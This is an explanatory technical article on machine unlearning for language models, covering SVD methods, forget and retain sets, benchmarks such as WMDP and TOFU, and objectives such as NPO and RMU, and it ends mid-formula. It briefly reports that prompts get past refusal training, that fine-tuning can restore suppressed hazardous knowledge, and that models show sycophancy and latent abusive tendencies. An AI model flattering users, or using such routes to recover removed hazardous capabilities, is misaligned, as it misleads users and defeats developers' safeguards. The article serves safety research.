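# Removing harmful capabilities from AI models by machine unlearning, and the limits of low-rank SVD methods

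## What machine unlearning is and the mathematics it uses

Machine unlearning is a family of techniques for making a trained machine-learning model lose chosen data, knowledge or behaviour without fully retraining it. A model trained on a large share of the internet learns things its developer wants removed, such as a private person's address, or laboratory knowledge that would help someone build a biological weapon. Deleting the source documents does not change a model that has already learned from them. Retraining without those documents would work, but a large language model (a network that predicts the next "token", a word or word fragment, in a text) takes so long and costs so much to train that retraining is often impractical, as Liu, Yao and colleagues (2024) point out in *Rethinking Machine Unlearning for Large Language Models*.

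Some unlearning methods use singular value decomposition (SVD) to locate the unwanted knowledge. SVD is a standard way of writing a matrix as a sum of simple parts ordered from largest to smallest. The developer picks out the few parts that seem to carry the unwanted knowledge and edits only those. The edit is small and takes little compute, but whether it leaves everything else intact depends on what the largest parts contain.

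### From deleting records to removing capabilities

The term "machine unlearning" dates from 2015, when Cao and Yang, in *Towards Making Systems Forget with Machine Unlearning*, asked how a learning system could quickly forget one training record. Their motives included privacy and security. An attacker who slips false examples into a malware detector's training data can make it miss malware until someone removes the examples. Their method rewrites the learning algorithm so that the model depends on its data only through a few sums. To forget a record, the operator subtracts its terms from the sums and recomputes the model. For a detector of malicious JavaScript, forgetting a record took under a second, while retraining took more than a day.

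*Machine Unlearning* (Bourtoule, Chandrasekaran and colleagues, 2019) explains that a record's contribution cannot be subtracted from a neural network, because each training update depends on all the updates before it. The paper instead prepares for deletion before training begins. It splits the data into 20 parts, trains a separate model on each and combines the models' predictions. Deleting a record then requires retraining only the model that used it, from a checkpoint saved before the record was introduced. On a data set of shopping records, this was 4.63 times faster than full retraining, and accuracy fell by less than two percentage points. On ImageNet, a much harder image-recognition task, it was only 1.36 times faster and accuracy fell by 19 points, though starting from a pretrained model recovered much of that loss. The method does not help a developer who has already trained one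 large model in the ordinary way.

Law created much of the pressure to develop machine unlearning. Article 17 of the European Union's *General Data Protection Regulation* (2016) gives people the right to have their personal data erased "without undue delay" on certain grounds, such as when they withdraw consent or when a company processed the data unlawfully. There are exceptions, including for legal claims and some scientific research. The article covers personal data but doesn't specify what should happen to a model that has learned from it. In a December 2024 opinion, the European Data Protection Board, which brings together the EU's privacy regulators, addressed that question. Regulators may order a company to erase part of a training set or, where that is impossible and the measure is proportionate, the whole set or the model itself (EDPB, 2024). In judging proportionality, they may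 consider whether the company could retrain the model instead.

Meanwhile researchers had extended unlearning from classifiers to image generators and language models, and the target had changed. Liu and colleagues distinguish removing the influence of particular data from removing a capability. Their example of a broad target is a 2023 experiment by Eldan and Russinovich, who tried to make a language model forget everything about Harry Potter, whether it had learned it from the novels, blog posts or news articles. No list of documents defines such a target. Work on images mostly continued to focus on removing the influence of particular data. *SEMU* (Sendera, Struski and colleagues, 2025), for instance, uses SVD to make image models forget chosen training pictures or a whole class of them.

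Dangerous knowledge became a standard target for unlearning with *The WMDP Benchmark* by Li, Pan and colleagues (2024), a set of 4,157 multiple-choice questions that stand in for hazardous knowledge in biology, chemistry and computer security. They proposed that companies unlearn such knowledge before releasing a model. The usual safeguard is to train the model to refuse harmful requests, but users keep finding prompts that get past the refusal. If unlearning has worked, those prompts produce nothing useful. Much of this knowledge is dual-use, meaning that defenders need it as well. Barez, Fu and colleagues (2025) add in *Open Problems in Machine Unlearning for AI Safety* that a model may rebuild a lost capability by combining harmless facts it still holds. They regard privacy, where the target is a specific and identifiable record, as the most viable use of unlearning, and capability control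 as much harder.

### The forget set, the retain set and the retrained model

Nearly every method starts from two collections of examples: a forget set, which represents what the model should lose, and a retain set, which represents what it should keep. Together they make up the whole training set when the request is to delete data, but both are only samples when the request is to remove a capability. *RepSelect* (Sondej, Yang and Mahdi, 2026), for example, uses 567 short texts that paraphrase facts from the WMDP questions to represent hazardous biology, and 1,000 harmless web texts from the same domain to represent what should remain. The model will have learned its biology from far more text than this.

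The exact standard for data deletion is a comparison with the same training procedure run on the retain set alone. Training involves chance (the order of the examples, the starting values of the weights), so two runs never give the same network. Bourtoule and colleagues therefore compare distributions, and count unlearning as successful when the distribution of models it produces matches the distribution from training without the deleted record. Researchers call this exact unlearning. Approximate unlearning only requires the distributions to be close. For language models, *SoK* (Ren, Xing and colleagues, 2025) defines the goal in terms of outputs. Unlearning should minimize the distance between p, the unlearned model's distribution over answers, and p*, the distribution from a model retrained without the forget set.

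A model can also fail this standard by forgetting too much, if it avoids the right answer more strongly than a model that never saw the data would. Experimenters can check for this directly on *TOFU*, a benchmark built on biographies of invented authors, because training the reference model is practical there. *Unlearning as Distribution Restoration* (2026) uses the benchmark to compare two groups of methods. The first contains gradient ascent, which runs training in reverse on the forget set, and a gentler variant called negative preference optimisation. The second contains methods that aim to restore the outputs the model would have had without the data. At matched levels of forgetting, the restoring methods ended about 0.1 from the retrained reference and the reversing methods 0.7 to 1.2, measured by Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of the difference between two probability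 distributions.

For dangerous capabilities, the retrained reference model is mostly hypothetical. Retraining costs too much, and nobody may know which records produced the capability, as Xu, Du and colleagues (2026) observe in *Machine Unlearning for Large Language Models*. A convenient forget set can leave out documents that contributed to it. Experimenters then have to use judgement to choose the target and the test, and a reported success holds only for those choices.

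### Suppression and removal

A model can stop giving an answer either because its weights, the numbers that training adjusts, no longer hold the knowledge (removal), or because they still hold it but the model no longer shows it (suppression). The clearest example of suppression is a model trained to refuse.

In *Robust LLM Unlearning Against Relearning Attacks*, Xiao, Xu and colleagues (2026) say that, ideally, the mutual information between the weights and the forget set should approach zero, so that even full knowledge of the weights would reveal nothing about the forget set. Taken literally, this is too strict for a capability, because the ordinary virology that the model should keep carries some information about hazardous virology. Mutual information is also impractical to measure in a network with billions of weights. A more workable criterion is that teaching the model the material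 again after removal should take about as much data and training as teaching it to a model that never had it.

Only testing the finished model can show whether a method removed a capability or suppressed it, because the method may not do what its designers intended. Ren and colleagues classify methods by intention and place gradient ascent under removal, but they also review growing evidence that such methods often behave like suppression. *Unlearning as Distribution Restoration* classifies gradient ascent as suppression.

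How much the difference between suppression and removal matters depends on what users can do to the model. Ren and colleagues suggest that suppression may be enough for filtering harmful knowledge, while data-protection law may demand removal. Relying on suppression for harmful knowledge is defensible when the model stays on a company's servers and users can only prompt it, since the company can filter the traffic and fix weaknesses as people find them. It is much less defensible once users can fine-tune the model, which means training it further, usually on a small data set. Anyone can download an open-weight model's parameters and fine-tune it, and some companies sell fine-tuning as a service, adjusting a copy of their model using examples the customer supplies.

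Fine-tuning changes the weights, so it can undo whatever kept the knowledge hidden, even unintentionally. Xiao and colleagues cite work in which fine-tuning on harmless, unrelated tasks reversed the unlearning. Li and colleagues raise the option that a company selling fine-tuning could run unlearning again on the customer's copy before serving it. The publisher of an open-weight model cannot do this because, as Sondej and colleagues stress, release is irreversible, and any shallow edit remains in every copy.

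### Weights, activations and gradients

The core of a network layer is a table of numbers, the weight matrix W. The layer takes a list of numbers, the vector a, from the previous layer and multiplies it by W to get an output vector z = Wa. Each entry of z is a weighted sum of the entries of a, using the weights in one row of W. Between such multiplications, the network applies simple non-linear functions. In Llama 3.1 8B, an open-weight language model from Meta that researchers use in many unlearning experiments, a typical large weight matrix has 14,336 rows and 4,096 columns, or about 59 million weights.

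Activations are the vectors that pass through the network. They differ for every token of every text, whereas the weights stay fixed after training. Researchers call the activations at a chosen layer the model's "representation" of a text.

Training uses a measure of error called the loss. For a language model, this is usually the negative logarithm of the probability the model assigned to the actual next token. The gradient of the loss with respect to W is a matrix of the same shape as W, and each entry is the rate at which the loss changes as the corresponding weight increases. A training step subtracts a small multiple of the gradient from W, while a step of gradient ascent on a forget set adds it.

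A layer's gradient has a structure on which SVD methods rely. Take a single token, and let g be the gradient of the loss with respect to the layer's output z. The weight in row i and column j affects the loss only through the output entry zᵢ, and it does so in proportion to the input entry aⱼ. Its gradient is therefore the product gᵢaⱼ. The full table of these products is the outer product of g and a, written gaᵀ. If g = (2, −1) and a = (1, 0, 3), the table has the rows (2, 0, 6) and (−1, 0, −3). Over many tokens the tables add up:

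∇L = g₁a₁ᵀ + g₂a₂ᵀ + … + g_T a_Tᵀ

The gradient of a layer's weight matrix W is a sum of outer products of output gradients and input activations. Sondej and colleagues start from this formula because it lets them treat the two factors separately. The formula also implies that a plain gradient step on a text cannot change how the layer responds to a direction v that is perpendicular to all of that text's input activations, because multiplying the gradient by v gives zero.

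### Singular value decomposition

SVD works on any matrix, whether it holds weights, gradients or activations. It writes the matrix A as a product, A = UΣVᵀ, which spelled out is a sum:

A = σ₁u₁v₁ᵀ + σ₂u₂v₂ᵀ + … + σ_R u_R v_Rᵀ

Each term is an outer product, like the gradient from a single token. The vectors v₁, v₂ and so on are the columns of V, and u₁, u₂ and so on are the columns of U. Within each set, the vectors have length one and are perpendicular to one another. The singular values σ are positive and sit on the diagonal of Σ, from largest to smallest. Multiplying by A turns the input direction v₁ into the output direction u₁ and scales it by σ₁, and likewise for every other pair.

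The number of terms, R, is the rank of the matrix, which is the number of independent directions it uses. The table above has rank one because both of its rows are multiples of (1, 0, 3). A gradient summed over 50 tokens has rank at most 50, no matter how large the matrix is.

Truncation means keeping the first r terms and dropping the rest. Eckart and Young proved in 1936 that no other matrix of rank r or less comes closer to A, if one measures distance by squaring the difference in every entry and adding up the squares. The error that remains is the sum of the squares of the dropped singular values. Explained variance is the share of the total that the kept terms account for:

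e_r = (σ₁² + … + σ_r²) / (σ₁² + … + σ_R²)

Suppose the singular values are 10, 5, 2 and 1. Their squares are 100, 25, 4 and 1, which add up to 130. The first term explains 77 per cent of this total and the first two explain 96 per cent, so a rank-two truncation discards half of the terms but loses only 4 per cent of the squared size. Strictly, "variance" is the right word only if the average has been subtracted from the data first. Xiao and colleagues do this with their activations, so their decomposition is the principal component analysis used in statistics. Sendera and colleagues use the word for gradients, where it means a share of squared size.

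An edit to a weight matrix also has a rank. Low-rank adaptation, or LoRA, reduces the resources needed for fine-tuning by freezing W and training only a low-rank matrix that is added to it. This low-rank matrix is stored as the product of a tall, thin matrix and a short, wide one. At rank 16, LoRA trains about 295,000 numbers for the Llama matrix described above, instead of 59 million.

The last tool is projection. To project a vector h onto a direction v of length one is to keep only the part of h that lies along v, which is ⟨h, v⟩v, where ⟨h, v⟩ is the sum of the products of matching entries. To project h away from v is to keep everything else:

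h − ⟨h, v⟩v

With h = (3, 4) and v = (1, 0), projecting h onto v gives (3, 0), and subtracting that projection from h leaves (0, 4). For several perpendicular directions, subtracting the projection onto each leaves a vector in their orthogonal complement, the space of vectors perpendicular to all of them. Replacing a layer's weight matrix W with W − (Wv)vᵀ builds the same operation into the layer, so its output no longer depends on the input's component along v. The change to W has rank one, which makes this about the simplest low-rank unlearning edit.

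The effect depends on which directions go into the formula. *Exploring and Bridging Knowledge Holes in Unlearned Multimodal Large Language Models* (2026) describes two opposite uses in the literature. Some researchers decompose activations from the forget set and project away from the leading directions to suppress the target. Others decompose activations from the retain set and keep their edits out of the leading directions to protect what should remain.

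By the Eckart–Young result, the leading directions of a forget set approximate its activations with the least squared error, but this does not imply that they capture what is specific to its subject. Their ranking depends on the scale of the activations and on how often content occurs. If someone multiplies one entry of every activation by ten and divides the matching column of W by ten, the layer computes exactly what it did before, but the decomposition of the activations ranks that entry's direction far higher. In a thousand passages on virology, almost every token carries grammar and general biology, and a hazardous detail may occur in only three passages. The first few terms reduce the squared error most by capturing what the passages have in common, much of which also appears in harmless text. When Sondej and colleagues decomposed activations from their biology forget set, they found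 that the largest directions carried mostly content shared with the retain set, and that smaller ones carried the specific details.

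## Deciding what should be removed and what should remain

The forget set determines what an SVD method finds, because the leading directions reflect whatever the texts have in common. Developers therefore begin an unlearning project by specifying what the model should lose, what it should keep and how much damage is tolerable. Barez and colleagues expect developers to revise this specification several times, much as designers of reinforcement-learning systems rewrite a reward after an agent exploits it.

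### What success means for each kind of target

When someone asks a company to delete particular training examples, an unlearned model can match a model retrained without those examples and still output information they contained. For example, if a deleted example includes a home address that also appears in other training documents, the retrained model can still output the address, so an unlearned model that does the same meets the standard.

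Removing a fact is a stricter requirement, because it covers every document that states the fact. Deeb and Roger (2024), in *Do Unlearning Methods Remove Information from Language Model Weights?*, define removal by supposing the fact had been different. For example, the World Health Organization was founded in 1948. If it had been founded in 1949, training would have produced slightly different weights. Unlearning has removed the founding year only if the weights it produces no longer differ predictably between the two cases. Formally, I(U(θ); Y) = 0, where Y is the answer, θ the trained weights, U the unlearning procedure and I the mutual information. The definition works only for facts that nobody could guess from more general knowledge.

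To unlearn a domain of hazardous knowledge, a model must also fail on questions that the forget set doesn't cover. Li and colleagues sort biology into three levels. The model should keep general biology but lose the second level, expert knowledge that brings someone closer to a weapon. The third level, instructions for a weapon, is too dangerous to put in a public data set, so they hope that removing the expert knowledge will also prevent the model from providing the instructions.

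A tendency is a way of responding, such as sycophancy (flattering users and endorsing whatever they believe) or abuse. After unlearning sycophancy, the model should answer the same prompts without flattery but still know what flattery is. Removal is hard to measure because a model can have a tendency that doesn't show in its answers. Sondej and colleagues found that harmful tendencies were largely suppressed in their models initially and appeared under fine-tuning, so a low rate of abusive answers after unlearning is, by itself, weak evidence that the tendency is gone.

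If every dog in a set of photographs is labelled, an experimenter can retrain an image classifier without the dog photographs and compare it with the unlearned one. The captioned web pictures used to train an image generator also include dogs in the background that the captions never mention, so the practical test is whether prompts for a dog still produce one and whether other prompts work as before.

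For data deletion, unlearning succeeds if the model matches one retrained without the forget set. A model could pass this test and still have a dangerous capability, because the retrained model may have it too. Barez and colleagues describe knowledge as fairly localised, while a capability arises from combining many pieces of knowledge, often from different fields. For example, a model could learn to plan a cyberattack from computer science textbooks that nobody would put in a forget set.

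Some leakage of this kind occurs even in TOFU, whose invented authors should be easy to separate. According to *Existing Large Language Model Unlearning Evaluations Are Inconclusive* (2025), fine-tuning on the retain set alone can teach a model about a forget set it was never trained on, because the two sets share accidental patterns.

### The dual-use objection

If harmless material can add up to a harmful capability, a developer may be unable to remove the capability and keep the material. The objection rests on four premises:

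1. A capability draws on many pieces of knowledge, spread across subjects and across the model's weights.
2. Most of these pieces have good uses. Writing secure code takes an understanding of how attackers break in, and the chemistry behind new medicines also underlies poisons.
3. Often only the context separates a good use from a bad one. A security professional and a criminal may need the same detail about the same vulnerability.
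4. A model that keeps the pieces can put them back together.

The developer must therefore either leave the capability in place or remove knowledge that legitimate users need. Suppose the model can infer a dangerous fact from two harmless ones. Deleting only the dangerous fact achieves nothing, because the model can infer it again. The developer could delete one of the harmless facts, which removes more than intended, or weaken the model's reasoning, which damages its reasoning about everything else. The remaining option is to train the model not to draw this one inference, but such a narrow exception is likely to be shallow. Barez and colleagues add that unlearning can also make a model less safe, because a model that no longer understands security vulnerabilities may fail to recognise and avoid them.

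There is good evidence that unlearning removes useful knowledge along with harmful knowledge. The method that Li and colleagues tested left college biology and computer science largely intact but removed introductory virology and computer security. They did not try to unlearn chemistry because they were unsure that the benefit would outweigh the loss of general ability. The evidence that models rebuild what they have lost is weaker. Barez and colleagues suggest that a model may, for example, find another route to a dangerous chemical, but their paper is a review and contains no experiment in which a model did so after unlearning.

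Fabien Roger replies to this kind of worry in *The case for unlearning that removes information from LLM weights* (2024), arguing that some information is very hard to rediscover from scratch. His first example is biology, particularly virology. This is plausible because much of biology consists of experimental results. A model can't deduce from general principles how a particular virus behaves in a particular cell culture, so someone has to run the experiment or tell the model the result.

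Roger thinks a model could work out other things given enough time, such as known classes of software vulnerability or techniques of persuasion. He thinks removing them would still help if someone monitors the model's written reasoning, since the model would have to rediscover them there. He also suggests treating skills as bundles of facts. For example, writing Python requires knowing its syntax, which a developer could remove. There is no test for this kind of removal. Deeb and Roger check for removal by retraining a model on some of the removed facts and asking about others. This requires facts that give no clue to one another, and they concede that coding can't be divided that way.

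Roger accepts that removal has two limits. It cannot let a student practise hacking in a competition while stopping a criminal from using the same skill. It also cannot stop a model from relearning something from text a user pastes into the prompt, or from rediscovering it by reasoning, and he expects this second problem to grow as models become more capable.

The objection therefore seems right about skills whose good and bad uses differ only in the user's intention, and about anything the model can derive from what it keeps. Roger seems right about arbitrary details, such as a private address or the exact conditions a laboratory protocol needs. Hazardous biology contains both kinds of knowledge, so "virology" is too coarse a target for a model that doctors will use. Removing all of virology may be acceptable for Roger's main purpose of limiting what a misaligned AI could do, because a developer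 could keep separate variants with and without the knowledge. Li and colleagues similarly propose giving the public the unlearned model and approved researchers the original, which only works if the original stays on the company's servers.

### What the benchmarks can show

Researchers commonly test unlearning on these five data sets. BeaverTails is a collection of prompts and responses labelled for harm, which experimenters have adapted for this use.

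| Data set | Target | How the model acquired it | Typical measure |
|---|---|---|---|
| WMDP | Hazardous knowledge in biology, chemistry and computer security | Pretraining | Accuracy on four-choice questions, where guessing scores 25% |
| TOFU | Facts about 200 invented authors, with 20 questions on each | Fine-tuning by the experimenter | Relative likelihood of the true answer; performance on other facts |
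| MUSE | Books and news articles | Fine-tuning by the experimenter | Verbatim recall, question answering, and whether an attacker can tell that a text was in the training data |
| RWKU | Knowledge about 200 famous people | Pretraining | Filling in blanks and answering questions |
| BeaverTails | Harmful responses, for example about animal abuse | Pretraining | Probability of a harmful response |

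WMDP is the closest of the five to the dangerous case, but Li and colleagues deliberately wrote its questions about precursors, neighbours and components of the truly dangerous knowledge, not that knowledge itself. To check that this substitute works, they also tested models on 122 biology questions that they had withheld as too sensitive to publish. Both before and after unlearning, models scored about the same on these as on the public questions. A low score suggests that a model lacks the knowledge to help an attacker, at least when someone asks it directly, but a high score doesn't establish that the model is dangerous, since it may be unable to combine what it knows into a working plan. *OpenUnlearning* (2025), a common software framework for such tests, lists 3,668 questions in WMDP instead of the 4,157 in Li and colleagues' paper.

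TOFU's advantage over WMDP is its retrained reference model. Experimenters ask a model to forget 1, 5 or 10 per cent of the authors in its dataset, and the larger requests show how damage spreads. *Unlearning in LLMs* (2026) reviews results in which negative preference optimisation achieved significant forgetting at every size, but the model's usefulness fell sharply as the forget set grew, and it lost adjacent knowledge.

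TOFU's scores may be misleading, however. *OpenUnlearning* points out that the benchmark reuses its training questions in the test, which may inflate results. *Reference-Specific Unlearning Metrics Can Hide the Truth* (2025) found that most methods improved greatly on TOFU's own measure of forgetting but remained unlike the reference, a model trained only on the retain set. Other models trained only on that set assigned the reference's answers a fairly high probability, while the unlearned models assigned them a much lower one.

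MUSE suits questions of copyright and privacy, where reproducing a passage word for word is itself the harm. RWKU tests for facts about real people that the model learned in pretraining. Sondej and colleagues chose the animal abuse category of BeaverTails because its harmful answers require no specialist knowledge, so a drop in the score reflects a change in the model's tendency to give such answers.

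TOFU and MUSE are weak tests of whether unlearning lasts, because both insert the knowledge by fine-tuning shortly before removing it. To test whether this matters, Deeb and Roger fine-tuned a model on a list of random names and birth years, unlearned the list, retrained the model on four fifths of it and asked about the rest. For two of three methods (gradient ascent combined with ordinary training on a retain set, and training on wrong answers), the model recovered less than 35 per cent of its earlier accuracy. A model that had never seen the list scored at most 31.2 per cent after the same retraining, so these two methods had left almost nothing to recover. For knowledge from pretraining, however, recovery exceeded 88 per cent with every method.

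Deeb and Roger suspect that fine-tuning makes superficial changes that are easy to reverse. Their evidence comes from a single inserted data set. The third method, RMU, which disturbs a model's activations on harmful prompts, did badly on the birthdays as well. Still, their evidence is enough reason not to assume that a method that does well on TOFU would remove virology a model learned in pretraining. Sondej and colleagues left TOFU and MUSE out of their experiments for this reason.

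### Building a retain set close to the target

Almost any unlearning method looks precise when the retain set is very different from the forget set, and *BLUR* (Hu, Kale and colleagues, 2025) argues that the usual benchmarks have this flaw. The researchers put two questions in one prompt, one about Harry Potter, which the model should have forgotten, and one about another fantasy series, which it should remember. Models gave much less of the retained information than when they were asked the second question alone. In another test, the researchers took ordinary multiple-choice questions, in subjects such as algebra, and replaced some wrong options with terms common in the forget set. Although the correct answers were unchanged, some unlearned models started to answer wrongly or at random, apparently because they had learned to react to keywords.

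Some questions involve both knowledge that should be removed and knowledge that should remain. One example from Hu and colleagues is whether Botox is an appropriate treatment for migraines, which is a routine medical question, but Botox is botulinum toxin, which can also be used as a weapon. No algorithm can determine whether the model should answer, so the developer has to decide such cases beforehand and put examples of them in the retain set if the model should still answer.

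Li and colleagues collected retain sets on general biology and computer security, but their method worked better with WikiText, a collection of Wikipedia articles. Text too similar to the forget set tended to restore the knowledge they were trying to remove. Using WikiText meant that the model also lost knowledge of virology, and they encouraged others to use the biology and security sets.

Sondej and colleagues did use harmless web text from the same field for hazardous biology and computer security, and they matched their other retain sets just as closely:

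- For RWKU, they unlearned the first ten people on the benchmark's list and retained passages about the next ten.
- For sycophancy, they kept the same 250 prompts and paired them with impartial answers, so that only the flattery differed between the sets.
- For animal abuse, a language model rewrote each harmful exchange as a kind one with nearly the same wording, turning "torture" into "nurture", for instance.

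The rewriting may not have been worth the effort, since the safe exchanges already in BeaverTails worked about as well. For the forget set, the researchers reduced each hazardous fact to three short paraphrases, because they found that surrounding a fact with harmless context increased the damage to everything else.

### Fixing the disruption budget in advance

Any method can forget more by breaking more of the model, so a comparison of methods means little unless all of them stop at the same amount of damage. Deeb and Roger allowed accuracy on the retained questions to fall by at most 5 per cent. Sondej and colleagues set their budget on the model's predictions, using the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the original model's distribution over the next token, p₀, and the edited model's, p:

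KL(p₀ ‖ p) = Σ p₀(x) log [p₀(x) / p(x)]

The sum runs over all possible next tokens x. They averaged the divergence over 128 WikiText passages held out from training, stopped unlearning when the average exceeded 0.01, and scored the last version of the model within that limit. For example, if the original model gives two possible tokens a probability of 50 per cent each, shifting them to 57 and 43 per cent gives a divergence of about 0.01. They preferred this measure to the loss on the retain set because it was less noisy and rose almost steadily during unlearning.

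The limit of 0.01 is a choice, so Sondej and colleagues also varied it from 0.003 to 0.3 on Llama 3.1 8B. At 0.3, their method, RepSelect, cut the probability of a hazardous answer after a fine-tuning attack to 0.5 per cent, compared with 7.7 per cent at 0.003. But accuracy on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice test of academic subjects, fell to 49 per cent, from 71 per cent in the original model. With limits up to 0.03, accuracy stayed at about 69 or 70 per cent. If they had set the limit after seeing these results, they could have picked the value that made their method look best.

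A developer who limits how much performance a model may lose on general text also needs a limit for subjects close to the target. In Li and colleagues' unlearning experiment with the 7-billion-parameter model Zephyr, overall MMLU accuracy fell only from 58.5 to 57.0 per cent, but accuracy on MMLU's virology questions dropped steeply. A developer who wants a model to keep introductory virology should set a separate limit on the loss in virology accuracy before unlearning begins.

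## Training objectives that make a model stop showing the target

With a forget set, a retain set and a limit on damage in place, the developer needs a training objective, the quantity that training lowers step by step. Most unlearning objectives have the form that Ren and colleagues set out:

L = L_forget + λ L_retain

The first term, the forget term, falls as the model loses the target, and the second, the retain term, rises as the model gets worse on the retain set or behaves differently there. The user sets the weight λ that balances them. The retain term is usually either the ordinary training loss on the retain set or the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the original model's predictions and the current ones. Using the divergence keeps the model close to its original predictions, whether or not they were right. The objectives below differ mainly in the forget term.

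### Lowering the probability of the answer

Gradient ascent uses the ordinary training loss with its sign reversed:

L_GA = average over the forget set of log π(y|x)

Here π(y|x) is the probability that the model assigns to the answer y given the prompt x. Minimising this loss pushes that probability towards zero. Ordinary training slows down by itself, because the gradient shrinks as the probability of the right answer approaches one. Gradient ascent doesn't slow down in this way, because a logarithm has no lower limit. Cutting a probability from 0.02 to 0.01 per cent lowers the loss as much as cutting it from 50 to 25 per cent, so training keeps reducing the probability of answers that the model stopped giving long ago.

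When gradient ascent fails, the model typically starts writing nonsense. In *Negative Preference Optimization*, Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2024) used gradient ascent to unlearn 5 per cent of TOFU's invented authors. The model's usefulness on other questions quickly fell to zero, and it began to write gibberish. The user has to choose the step size and when to stop, and the right stopping point is hard to find. On the smallest TOFU request, forgetting was best at the sixth gradient step and then deteriorated drastically. The best stopping point varied from task to task, and Zhang and colleagues could find no pattern.

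Gradient difference adds ordinary training on the retain set:

L_GD = L_GA − λ × (average over the retain set of log π(y|x))

Adding the retain term prevents the worst of the collapse. On the 5 per cent request, Fan, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Simplicity Prevails*, measured a usefulness score of 0.62 before unlearning, 0.00 after gradient ascent and 0.56 after gradient difference. But the forget term still has no lower bound, and the retain term protects only what the retain set covers, so the method typically fails by damaging whatever the retain set leaves out. The user has to choose λ and the retain set. The two gradients can also conflict. Ren and colleagues describe a remedy that scales both to length one before combining them, so that a large forget gradient cannot overwhelm the retain gradient.

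Zhang and colleagues proposed negative preference optimisation (NPO) to slow the collapse down. They adapted it from direct preference optimisation, a method that trains chatbots on pairs of responses, one preferred and one rejected. NPO has no preferred response and treats every answer in the forget set as a rejected one:

L_NPO = average over the forget set of (2/β) log[1 + (π/π₀)^β]

In this formula π is the current model's probability for the answer and π₀ the original model's. The loss cannot fall below zero, which it approaches as π becomes much smaller than π₀. Its gradient equals the gradient-ascent gradient multiplied by a weight:

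w = 2π^β / (π^β + π₀^β)

The weight w starts at 1 and shrinks as the probability falls. Once an answer is a hundred times less likely than at the start, w is about 0.02 if β = 1, but still about 0.77 if β = 0.1. A smaller β therefore keeps the updates strong for longer, and as β approaches zero NPO becomes gradient ascent. Zhang and colleagues proved that, for a simple logistic model, the distance from the starting point grows in proportion to the number of steps under gradient ascent, but only with the logarithm of that number under NPO.

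NPO's results also depend on the weight of the retain term. When Zhang and colleagues raised the weight from 0 to 2 on the 10 per cent TOFU request, the model kept more of its usefulness, as they expected. To their surprise, its answers about the forgotten authors also became closer to those of a retrained model. Raising the weight to 5 undid some of that gain. They suspect that the retain term preserves the form of an answer while NPO removes its content, which would explain why their model answered in fluent sentences with the wrong details.

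Fan and colleagues found two weaknesses in NPO. First, w is close to 1 for every example at the start, so NPO behaves like gradient ascent in the first pass through the data and can do much of its damage there. Second, NPO judges each answer by how far its probability has fallen from π₀, regardless of how hard that answer is to forget. On TOFU, NPO scored 0.81 for forgetting the longer half of the answers but only 0.58 for the shorter half, where 1 means no detectable difference from a retrained model. Their alternative, SimNPO, drops π₀ and takes the length of the answer, |y| tokens, into account:

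L_SimNPO = average over the forget set of (2/β) log[1 + e^γ π^(β/|y|)]

SimNPO pushes down the typical probability per token, π^(1/|y|), in absolute terms. If two answers have the same typical probability, SimNPO pushes down each token of a 20-token answer a quarter as hard as each token of a 5-token answer. The user chooses β and the margin γ. A larger γ suppresses answers more deeply but makes the model less useful sooner, so Fan and colleagues normally set it to zero. SimNPO can still damage the model broadly while forgetting too little. On MUSE's news articles, the model's score on questions it should still answer fell from 54 to 40, compared with 38 for NPO. Its score on the questions it should have forgotten was 45, while a retrained model scored 33.

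### Training on wrong answers

For image models, a common alternative is random relabelling. To make a ten-class image classifier forget dogs, the user gives every dog photograph a random wrong label ỹ and trains in the ordinary way:

L_relabel = − average over the forget set of log π(ỹ|x)

Relabelling is ordinary training on false labels, so its loss has a minimum at which training can settle, unlike gradient ascent. The user's choice of replacement labels determines what the model learns. Suppose each dog image gets one of the nine other labels with equal probability. The prediction with the lowest loss is then one ninth for each wrong class and zero for "dog". To make this prediction for dogs and confident ones for everything else, the network must still be able to recognise dogs. A network retrained without any dogs would more likely mistake them for cats.

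Zhang and colleagues tested a version of random relabelling in a small synthetic experiment with two classes, replacing the labels of 200 examples with coin flips. It was the only method in the experiment that did not bring the model's predictions on those examples close to the retrained model's within 1,200 steps.

For language models, the equivalent is to train on an invented answer or on "I don't know". Ren and colleagues count both as suppression. The "I don't know" answers tend to spread to other questions, and Zhang and colleagues saw models give them to common-sense questions as well.

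An objective that acts only on the output can also stop a model from producing an answer but leave the knowledge usable in another form. Of the several such objectives that Sondej and Yang (2025) tried in *Collapse of Irrelevant Representations (CIR) Ensures Robust and Non-Disruptive LLM Unlearning*, the best directly lowered the raw score of the correct token, before the network converts scores into probabilities. It strongly suppressed the model's recall of hazardous answers, but the model could still recognise them among multiple-choice options. Objectives that act on the model's internal activations removed both abilities.

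### Disturbing the activations

Each layer of a language model has two parts. Attention combines information from different tokens, and a multilayer perceptron (MLP) then processes each token separately. Both add their outputs to a running vector for the token, the hidden state h. Representation misdirection for unlearning (RMU) trains the model so that, on forget texts, the hidden state at one chosen layer moves towards a fixed random vector:

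L_RMU = average over forget tokens of ‖h − c·u‖² + α × (average over retain tokens of ‖h − h₀‖²)

In RMU, u is a random unit vector, so its direction carries no information about the subject being unlearned. The scalar c sets the target's distance from the origin, and h₀ is the hidden state in the original model. The second term penalizes changes to the activations on retain texts. In the first version of the method, Li and colleagues used a direction related to the subject. They took the model's activations on a prompt calling it a novice in, for example, penetration testing, subtracted its activations on a prompt calling it an expert, and pushed the hidden states along the difference.

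The user has to choose the layer, c, α and the retain set. Li and colleagues found it was enough to compute the loss at one layer and update only that layer and the two before it, which saved enough memory to unlearn from a model with 34 billion parameters. The right c depends on the layer, because activations tend to be larger in later layers, and a value large enough to overwhelm an early layer's activations may barely change a late layer's. *Improving LLM Unlearning Robustness via Random Perturbations* (2025) describes a variant called Adaptive RMU, which therefore makes the target's length a multiple of the original activation's length.

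RMU typically fails by damaging more than the hazardous knowledge it targets. On hazardous text, the layers after the chosen one receive a vector unlike any they received in training, so the model's output degenerates. The same can happen on harmless text that produces similar activations, which is consistent with the model's loss of introductory virology knowledge in Li and colleagues' experiment.

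MLP breaking, which Sondej and Yang introduced, has no target vector. It only requires the new activations to stop resembling the old ones. An earlier method called Circuit Breakers did this by reducing the cosine similarity between the current and original hidden states, which measures the angle between them and ignores their length. Sondej and Yang noticed that training can lower this measure without removing anything. Take the original vector (3, 4) and add the long perpendicular vector (40, −30). The sum, (43, −26), has a cosine similarity of only 0.1 with the original, although the original is still there in full. They replaced the cosine with the dot product, which adding the perpendicular vector does not change. In the form that Xiao and colleagues use, the objective is:

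L_MLP = average over forget tokens of max(0, ⟨h, h₀⟩) / ‖h₀‖²

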